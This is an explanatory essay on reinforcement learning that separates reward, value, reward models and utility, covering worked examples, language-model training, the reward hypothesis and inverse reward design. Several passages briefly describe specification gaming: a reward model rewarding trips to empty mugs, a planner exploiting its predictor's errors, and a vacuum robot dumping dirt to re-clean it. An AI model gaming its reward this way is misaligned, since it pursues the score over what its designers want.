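# Reward signals, value functions, reward models and utility functions: what each is meant to track

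## The four quantities in one small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more common. Programs have learned to play chess and Go this way, and the method is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

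People who ask what a system trained with rewards "wants" may have any of four quantities in mind: the reward in training, a learned model of that reward, the value function, which forecasts future reward, or a utility function, which an observer attributes to the agent to describe its choices. All four assign numbers to things, and higher is better, so writers easily swap the names. One essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) appeared as *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) and again as *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, with a note that reward and utility functions are "in practice the same". Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. The differences are easier to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

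### A robot, three cells and a cup of coffee

A robot stands in a row of three cells, A, B and C, with a cup of coffee in C. At each step it moves one cell left or right, but if it tries to move left from A, it hits the wall and stays in A. Reaching the coffee gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

This is a tiny Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's cell. The action is its choice, left or right. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions; "always go right" is one policy, and tossing a coin at every step is another. The process also needs a rule for which state and reward follow each action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement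 Learning: An Introduction* (2018), also requires the state to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot's cell meets that condition as long as the coffee stays in the same place.

The reward function is the rule "1 for arriving at the coffee, 0 otherwise". The reward signal is the series of numbers that reaches the learning algorithm. For a direct trip from A, those numbers are 0, then 1. The function and the signal normally agree, but if a faulty sensor reported coffee in B, they would differ, and the algorithm would have only the faulty numbers to learn from.

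Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the chip that does it sits inside the robot's casing. They treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and the agent must not be able to change the reward at will because the reward defines the task. The agent may still know fully how the computation works.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones counting for less:

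G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

γ (gamma) is the discount, 0.9 in this example. A direct trip from A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a direct trip from B has a return of 1. Without the discount, a robot that wandered for a hundred steps before fetching the coffee would get the same return as one that went straight there. One of the chapter's exercises describes this problem in a maze robot, whose designer gives a reward of 1 for escape and 0 otherwise, applies no discount, and sees no improvement with training.

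### Value as a forecast

The value function gives the return to expect from a state under a particular policy. (A second version, the action-value function, gives the return to expect from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.) The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the value of the next one:

V(s) = the expected value of r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ the state it leads to. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so V(C) = 0. For the policy "always go right" the rest follows by working backwards:

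V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Even here, reward and value are highest at different cells. Entering C gives the only reward, but B has the highest value in the row. C's value is zero because there is no reward left to collect once the robot enters it. Sutton and Barto give a larger example, a five-by-five grid in which the agent moves at random and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10, but that cell's value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent near an edge. Leaving another gives a reward of 5, and that cell's value is 5.3 because the agent lands where its expected future reward is positive.

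Value also depends on the policy, unlike the reward function. If the coffee robot chooses each action by tossing a coin, the same two equations give V(B) ≈ 0.79 and V(A) ≈ 0.65. Both values are lower than before because this robot wastes time.

An agent seldom starts out with the right values and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one a step later. The difference between them is the temporal-difference error:

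δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The algorithm then adds δ times the step size to V(s). Suppose all the estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the robot goes right from A. The first move yields no reward and leads to a cell with an estimate of 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. The second move reaches the coffee, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and V(B) rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(A) rises to 0.225. The effect of the reward spreads back one cell per trip, and with more trips V(B) approaches 1 and V(A) approaches 0.9.

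The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return. It would have moved V(A) to 0.45 after the first trip. Waiting is faster in a corridor this short, but on long tasks it can delay learning. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the textbook, describes a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive but after 25 minutes is stuck in a traffic jam, with another 25 to go. A temporal-difference learner can raise the estimate for the whole journey towards 50 minutes before getting home.

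Values exist only as predictions of reward, but the agent chooses its actions mostly by value. Sutton and Barto make both points in *Introduction*, their opening chapter, and add that values are much harder to determine, because the environment provides rewards directly while the agent must keep re-estimating values from experience. A value function can therefore be factually wrong, for example if it predicts a return of 1 and the returns average 0.6. A reward function makes no predictions, so it can be wrong only by comparison with what its designer intended. Whether every goal can be expressed as a reward is a separate dispute.

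### Two things with the name "reward model"

Now suppose the robot has no coffee sensor. A person watches recordings of its trips and judges which are better, and the trainer fits a neural network, the reward model, to those judgments. During training the reward model scores every new trip, and its score is the reward, so its errors affect what the robot learns. If it gives high scores to any trip that ends beside a mug, full or empty, training rewards trips to empty mugs and pushes the policy towards them.

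The agent's reward predictor is part of the robot. In Sutton and Barto's account, an agent may have a model of its environment that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. A robot with such a model can compare plans before it moves. If the predictor is mistaken, the robot makes a bad plan, but the mistake doesn't change the reward. Experience can correct the predictor, for example when it predicts a reward of 1 and the robot receives 0.

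The predictor also differs from the value function, although both predict future reward. For a move right from A, a correct predictor gives 0 because that step gives no reward. The value of the same move is 0.9.

*AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes a hazard of planning with a learned predictor. The planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions will be errors, made in odd situations far from the training data. A harder search finds more of these errors. The essay also describes a less obvious failure, in which an agent that begins badly receives almost no reward, its predictor comes to forecast low reward everywhere, and the agent stops trying actions that would have worked. Enforced exploration helps against this, as does a penalty for straying too far from an earlier policy.

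### Utility

A utility function, a concept from decision theory, assigns a number to each outcome so that ranking options by the expected value of those numbers gives the same order as a given set of preferences. The agent does not need to compute this function internally.

The main result is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

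- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers one lottery to a second, and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise.
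- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u over outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected u. The continuity axiom lets us assign values to u. Suppose u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a lottery that gives coffee with probability 0.6 and water otherwise, then u(tea) = 0.6.

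The indifference point is also useful for checking a reward function. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. The indifference point is one crash in six attempts, a risk few passengers would take. Knox and colleagues applied a cruder check to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving and found that seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway to its destination above staying parked.

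The theorem holds only under conditions that people do not reliably meet. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the preferences trainers collect from people drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choice is complex. The traditional argument against circular preferences is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up with what it started with, but less money. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* replies that perfect consistency requires more computation than any real agent has, and that a victim can stop trading with someone who keeps winning.

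That essay treats reward and utility as the same because either can represent a preference ordering over states. Even as representations, the two match only loosely. In Knox's table of equivalent terms, utility corresponds to the return, and the reward for a single step has no counterpart in utility theory. The difference matters in practice because adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy, whereas adding a constant to every utility leaves all preferences over lotteries unchanged. If every step's reward in the coffee example increases by 0.2, fetching the coffee from B returns 1.2 and ends the episode, while wandering between A and B for ever returns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is now to avoid the coffee.

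### Moving the coffee

Training with the original rewards has finished, and the robot goes right from every cell. Someone then moves the coffee from C to A, changes nothing else and puts the robot in B.

The reward changes at once. The trainer's rule rewards arriving at the coffee, so entering A now gives 1 and entering C gives 0. If the rule had named cell C instead, it would be wrong, because it would still reward arriving at an empty cell. Knox raises this problem for a grid in which the reward function penalizes every step that does not lead towards the goal. That function has the route built into it, so it fails when the goal moves, whereas a penalty of 1 for every step until arrival still works. A trainer's reward model may or may not still be correct, because a network fitted to recordings in which the coffee always stood in C could have learned to reward reaching either the mug or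 the cell.

The policy does not change. The robot goes right, arrives in C and receives 0. We can't predict what it does next, because every training episode ended in C and no reward ever shaped its choice there. If it keeps pushing right against the wall, the return is 0.

The value estimates are now stale. The robot still has V(B) = 1, but the true value of B under its policy has fallen to 0. The estimate stays at 1 while learning is off. If learning were on, the first step would give a temporal-difference error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and a step size of 0.5 would lower the estimate to 0.5. The agent's reward predictor is out of date in the same way, and a robot that planned with it would plan the same useless trip. Sometimes only some of the estimates go stale. In Sutton and Barto's example, a commuter moves to a new office building but still joins the highway at the same place. The old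 estimates from the highway onwards remain good, and only the first stretch needs relearning.

An observer who had watched the earlier trips could reasonably have attributed to the robot a utility function that assigns 1 to ending up with coffee and 0 to ending up without it. That function predicts a left turn at B, but the robot turns right. The observer now has to revise the description, perhaps by assigning the utility to being in C, although a bare habit of going right fits just as well. Nothing inside the robot has changed, and the old function fit the earlier trips only because the coffee had always been in C.

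The cell alone is also no longer an adequate state, because the right move now depends on where the coffee is. A robot might well have turned left if its state had included the coffee's position and it had trained with the coffee in many places.

### The same parts in a language model

To apply reinforcement learning to a language model, researchers treat writing as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the language model, because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens.

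The reward comes from a grader, often as a single score for the finished answer. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) distinguishes rule-based rewards, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, from learned reward models, some of which also score intermediate steps. If a rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of answering correctly, as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) observes. A learned reward model's score has no such clear meaning. Lambert describes the model as a moving, noisy proxy, and Knox does not count it as a reward function in the usual sense.

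Whether there is a value function depends on the algorithm. According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), the main algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function trained alongside it. The critic supplies a baseline, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 for a problem and the model gets it right. The reward of 1 exceeds the prediction by 0.75, which is called the advantage. Because the advantage is positive, PPO makes that answer more likely, but it limits how far any one update can move the policy.

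The critic can also give credit before the grader has scored anything. If its forecast jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 after one line of working, and there is no discount, the temporal-difference error at that line is 0.5. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) uses the common formula for combining such errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ (lambda) ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the method uses only the next error. When λ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, leaving the actual return minus the forecast at step t. The method then relies less on the critic and more on how the particular answer happened to turn out.

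GRPO has no critic, so a GRPO run has no separate value function at any point. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Omitting the critic saves memory and computation, since a critic is typically as large as the language model being trained. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on people's comparisons.

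After training, users normally interact only with the policy. The grader and any critic are no longer needed, though *From Critic to Confidence* uses the critic to estimate how far to trust the model's numerical predictions. These algorithms have no dedicated reward predictor for the agent, and no utility function unless an observer writes one down. A language model may still form expectations about what its grader will reward, but whether it acts on them has to be tested by experiment.

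| Quantity | Input | Output | Who or what computes it | When it is used | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What happened at a step or in an episode | A number | The environment, or a rule the trainer wrote | Training | It pays for something other than the intended goal |
| Reward signal | The same events, as a sensor or grader records them | The number that reaches the learning algorithm | The sensor or the grader's software | Training | A fault or tampering makes it differ from the reward function |
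| Trainer's reward model | A recorded episode or a text | A score that serves as the reward | A network outside the agent | Training | Its scores depart from the judgments people would give |
| Agent's reward predictor | A state and a possible action | The reward to expect from that step | A part of the agent | Planning, during training or afterwards | A different reward arrives |
| Value function (critic) | A state, or a state and an action, under a given policy | The return to expect | A table or network that learns alongside the policy | Training, and in some agents the choice of actions | Average returns differ from the forecast |
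| Utility function | An outcome | A number, with arbitrary zero and unit | An observer | Describing and predicting choices | The agent ranks options in a different order |

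## The view that reward defines the goal

The coffee robot's trainer wanted it to fetch coffee and wrote a reward function that rewarded the robot for doing so. On the standard view in reinforcement learning, the goal and the reward function are equivalent, because having a goal means maximizing some reward. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time.

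Sutton and Barto's textbook supports the hypothesis mainly with examples. To teach a robot to walk, a designer can reward forward motion at every time step. A chess program can earn 1 for a win and lose 1 for a defeat, but it should earn nothing for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and still lose the game. Reward in this sense is also distinct from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training for a later achievement.

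If the hypothesis is right, the other quantities can be understood in terms of reward. The value function estimates how fully the agent can expect to achieve its goal from its current state, so an error in it misjudges the agent's prospects but doesn't change the goal. Utility is the return, although the AI safety researcher Alex Turner denies that reward is a kind of utility. A trainer's reward model is an attempt to write down the goal. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if both this definition and the hypothesis are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

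### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) go further and propose that perception, planning, language and the other abilities we call intelligence arise because they help an agent maximize reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to stay fed has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are and bluff rivals who might steal them.

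Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be represented by some reward. *Reward is enough* makes a separate claim about the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing a single reward in a rich enough world. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earned a reward of 1 for every round pebble might start by learning to recognize pebbles and end by building a corporation to collect them.

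The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero's only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all of these together, along with openings that were new to human players. They add that a single goal explains why an agent has an ability at all, which a separate goal for each ability does not.

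TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because the only support offered is repeated claims that known solutions are consistent with it. This is a good objection to the squirrel example, since one can always find some reward that a squirrel's behaviour maximizes. It is a weaker objection to the AlphaZero example, because the programmers fixed the reward before any of the abilities appeared. But most human purposes, unlike Go, have no agreed score. McGill University's course slides *Reward is Enough*, though sympathetic to the thesis, have the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough".

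### What must hold for the hypothesis to be true

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single deterministic policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But a goal of this sort doesn't rank failures, so it doesn't specify whether delivering coffee late is better than spilling it on the carpet.

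Bowling and colleagues therefore treat a goal as a preference ranking over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the agent always prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces. The ranking is defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen.

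The ranking must first satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each of which excludes some goals. Completeness excludes goals that leave two outcomes unranked. An agent may be indifferent between justice and mercy, but it must be able to compare them. Transitivity excludes goals that rank outcomes in a circle. Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

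Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) give the example of an agent that should reach a target but "avoid lava at all costs". Taken literally, this means no chance of lava, however small, is worth taking. No odds would then make the agent indifferent between staying put and a gamble that ends either at the target or in lava, which violates continuity.

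These four axioms already guarantee a reward function of a sort. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, the rewards over an episode add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it may require remembering the entire history up to that point.

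Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, if the same step t comes before two possible futures, A and B, the preference between the longer histories must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B, for some γ(t) from 0 to 1.

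Lotteries make this talk of strength precise. When γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One toss gives either A after step t or B straight away, and the other gives either B after step t or A straight away. In other words, the agent doesn't care which future the extra step delays. For other values of γ(t), the two sides of the coin have unequal weights, and the indifference works out as:

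u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes:

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the return, built up one step at a time, and it has the same form as the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any ranking with a Markov reward function of this kind satisfies all five axioms. They formalized the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

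The preferences also determine the discount. If taking a step once has a utility of 1 and taking it twice has a utility of 1.9, its discount is 0.9. Different steps may have different discounts, and a discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode. The reward function is unique except for its unit. Ordinary utilities also have an arbitrary zero, but here the empty history fixes the zero. That is why adding 0.2 to every reward in the coffee example changed the robot's best policy.

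The fifth axiom excludes, for example, a taste for variety. Suppose someone wants tea after a coffee and coffee after a tea. The first preference implies that tea is better than coffee, the second implies the reverse, and no multiplier from 0 to 1 can turn one preference into the other.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals with this problem. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a Markov reward function. The task can take three forms, and examples from Abel and Herrmann show the difference:

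- A set of acceptable policies, such as all those that reach the target in fewer than ten steps on average.
- A ranking of policies, in which reaching the target within five steps is best, within ten is second best, and anything slower is not worth the trouble.
- A ranking of trajectories, that is, of particular sequences of states and actions, in which safe arrivals come first and any contact with lava comes last.

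For each form, they prove that some tasks have no suitable reward function. Their main counterexample has only two states and two actions. It can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing either button takes the agent to the other room. The task is to press a different colour in each room, so only the policies red–blue and blue–red are acceptable.

Suppose a reward function makes both acceptable policies, red–blue and blue–red, optimal. Then red and blue are both optimal actions in each room. Any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, so red–red and blue–blue are optimal too.

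It doesn't help to let one acceptable policy score higher than the other, as long as both beat the unacceptable ones. Call the rewards in the first room R₁ and B₁, and those in the second R₂ and B₂. Over one visit to each room, the returns are:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red–blue | Yes | R₁ + γB₂ |
| Blue–red | Yes | B₁ + γR₂ |
| Red–red | No | R₁ + γR₂ |
| Blue–blue | No | B₁ + γB₂ |

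The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to R₁ + B₁ + γ(R₂ + B₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards and discount can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises in a grid when the task is to pick any direction and always move that way.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, because blue is better than red after red but worse than red after blue. They are less troubled by another of Abel's counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. These policies produce identical histories, so on their account neither could be better than the other under any goal.

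Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what designers want, so the results don't measure how often the problem arises in practice. An efficient algorithm can check whether a given task has a suitable reward function and return one if it does.

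They also tested the algorithm on a small grid with a target, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the algorithm's rewards quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents trained on the usual rewards, 1 for the target and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour, because those rewards looked reasonable but expressed a slightly different task. Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be working in.

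### Several goals at once

Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar Markov reward function can express certain tasks with several objectives, certain risk-averse tasks, or certain "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

The usual way to handle several objectives is to weight them and add them up. For example, an autonomous taxi can earn points for punctuality and lose points for danger and wasted energy. Silver and colleagues say a single number can represent such combined goals, and they are right wherever someone can supply the weights. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number is sufficient. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an online post about their preprint, members of the group respond to the charge that they are attacking a straw man. They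 quote the definition of reward in *Reward is enough* as "a special scalar observation".

Separate rewards for separate objectives express more than a single reward does. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura shows that multiple rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For the two-button task, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and both totals would have to be above zero.

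According to Bowling and colleagues, such a goal breaks at least one of the axioms. They show this for goals with constraints, which the taxi can illustrate. Suppose it should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. A fast route earns 10 and uses 12 units, and a slow route earns 4 and uses 6. The fast route exceeds the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives at all. The fast plan then earns 5 on average and uses 6 units, while the slow plan earns 2 and uses 3. Both are within the limit, so the fast plan is better. Mixing each route with the same third option, not driving, has reversed their order, which violates the independence axiom. An operator with a fixed energy budget could reasonably want this, although a defender of scalar reward might answer that few budgets are absolute and that a large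 penalty for energy use would usually be enough.

Some goals may be impossible to weigh against each other. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on one scale, or happiness and justice. If someone can't choose between the walk and the breakfast, and still can't choose when the breakfast is made slightly better, they aren't simply indifferent, and no single number can represent their preference. The other two dogmas are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. The paper recommends dropping both, but asks only for a more nuanced view of the reward hypothesis. It accepts that the hypothesis has served the field well, and recommends that designers learn what the axioms exclude and consider other ways to express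 goals.

### Attitudes to risk

Some forms of risk aversion can be expressed with reward. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total winnings is risk-averse and satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A Markov reward function can represent its goal as long as the state includes a running total of its winnings.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which an agent dislikes variance. Suppose the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second number, also 0 or 1, and scores each policy by the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best choice depends on the first number, so no Markov reward function can make this policy optimal unless the state records that number.

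That repair gives the right behaviour in this one environment, but the variance penalty still violates independence. Under the same penalty, a certain 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. If a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a payment of 10, the gamble scores higher, at about −49 compared with −55 for the certain 1.

People make similar reversals in the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite against independence. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing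 the goals people can state from the way they behave. This reply will persuade only those who already accept independence as a rule for rational goals.

### What richer states cost

Defenders of the hypothesis can repair failures of the fifth axiom by including more of the past in the state. In the two-button task, the state can record the colour of the last button pressed, and the reward can be 1 for pressing the other colour. The task then has four states, one for each combination of room and colour, instead of two.

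The number of histories an agent may have to distinguish grows quickly as a goal depends on more of the past. Pressing one of two buttons twenty times can produce more than a million different histories, and an agent that must treat each one separately has little chance to reuse what it learns. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues warn that bounded agents and bounded observers may both be unable to compute such rewards.

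Compact records of the past help in some cases. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reward machines and linear temporal logic can both express the two-button ranking. Reward machines are small automata that track the relevant events, and linear temporal logic is a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches A". But the logic cannot express some rankings that an ordinary Markov reward can, so it isn't a general replacement.

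Richer states also make the hypothesis a weaker claim. If a designer may enlarge the state until some reward fits, the fifth axiom no longer constrains anything, and goals need only satisfy the other four. Those four still rule out some goals, because more memory will not make an agent compare things it finds incomparable or accept a tiny risk that it rejects whatever it is offered in return.

### From a written goal to an agent's goal

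All these results concern whether a suitable reward function exists. Abel and colleagues explicitly ignore the effect of reward on learning and define Bob as an agent that maximizes reward. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents will learn to maximize reward in complex environments, but they don't guarantee how efficiently, and they acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificial environments. In a footnote, they allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal its designers had in mind.

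Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's goals from its designer's. When the goals are the designer's, their theorem derives a reward function from the designer's preferences, but it does not establish what an agent will prefer after training on that function. In the coffee example, the rule that rewards reaching the coffee matches the trainer's goal wherever the coffee is, yet the robot trained on it still walked to the empty cell.

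## The view that reward is evidence of what people want

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues derives a reward function from a designer's preferences. Designers rarely work in that order. They picture a few situations, write a reward function that gives good behaviour in those, and find out later what they left out. A second view of reward therefore holds that the true objective is what people want, and that any reward function is only evidence of it.

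*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This robot is succeeding on a constitutive reading, where the reward defines success. On an evidential reading, the reward was only poor evidence that the owner wanted clean floors.

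The two readings also suggest different designs. An agent that is certain of its objective has no reason to be cautious in pursuing it. An agent that treats the reward as evidence of an objective it can't observe directly should be slower to take steps it can't undo, because later evidence may show that it was wrong about the objective.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns the view that reward is evidence of what people want into an inference problem. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function favours speed and discourages driving on grass. Rob then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. The value her function gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that takes it literally may drive in.

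Rob should instead work out what Alice could have meant, given where she expected him to drive. The key assumption is that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour, by their true objective, in the training environment:

P(designed reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate true reward, given the reward Alice wrote.

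Two candidates might be identical except that one subtracts 10 for each lava cell and the other subtracts nothing. The training environment has no lava, so any behaviour there has the same return under both, and Alice was equally likely to write her function whichever candidate she had in mind. Rob can learn from her function how she weighs grass against distance, but it doesn't change his beliefs about lava.

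The same reasoning applies to the coffee robot. In training, it makes the same trips whether the rule refers to the coffee or to cell C. Once the coffee was in A, a robot that considered both rules possible would have good reason to ask before moving.

Uncertainty about the reward does not make a robot more cautious if the robot maximizes expected reward. If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its expected reward is 0, and the robot drives straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of candidate reward functions and had the robot plan for the worst of them.

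"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in grid worlds called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements for each cell. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the designed reward literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, went to a target that both sensors recognized.

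A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions will work better. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true objective, and they considered only weighted sums of features. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each environment. Its method then combines these functions as separate pieces of evidence.

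### Teaching the robot

A person's behaviour is also evidence of what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and infers a reward function that would explain it. But a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should aim for the owner to have coffee, rather than to have coffee itself.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function's parameters θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

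Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person can sometimes teach a robot better by doing the task slightly less well. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

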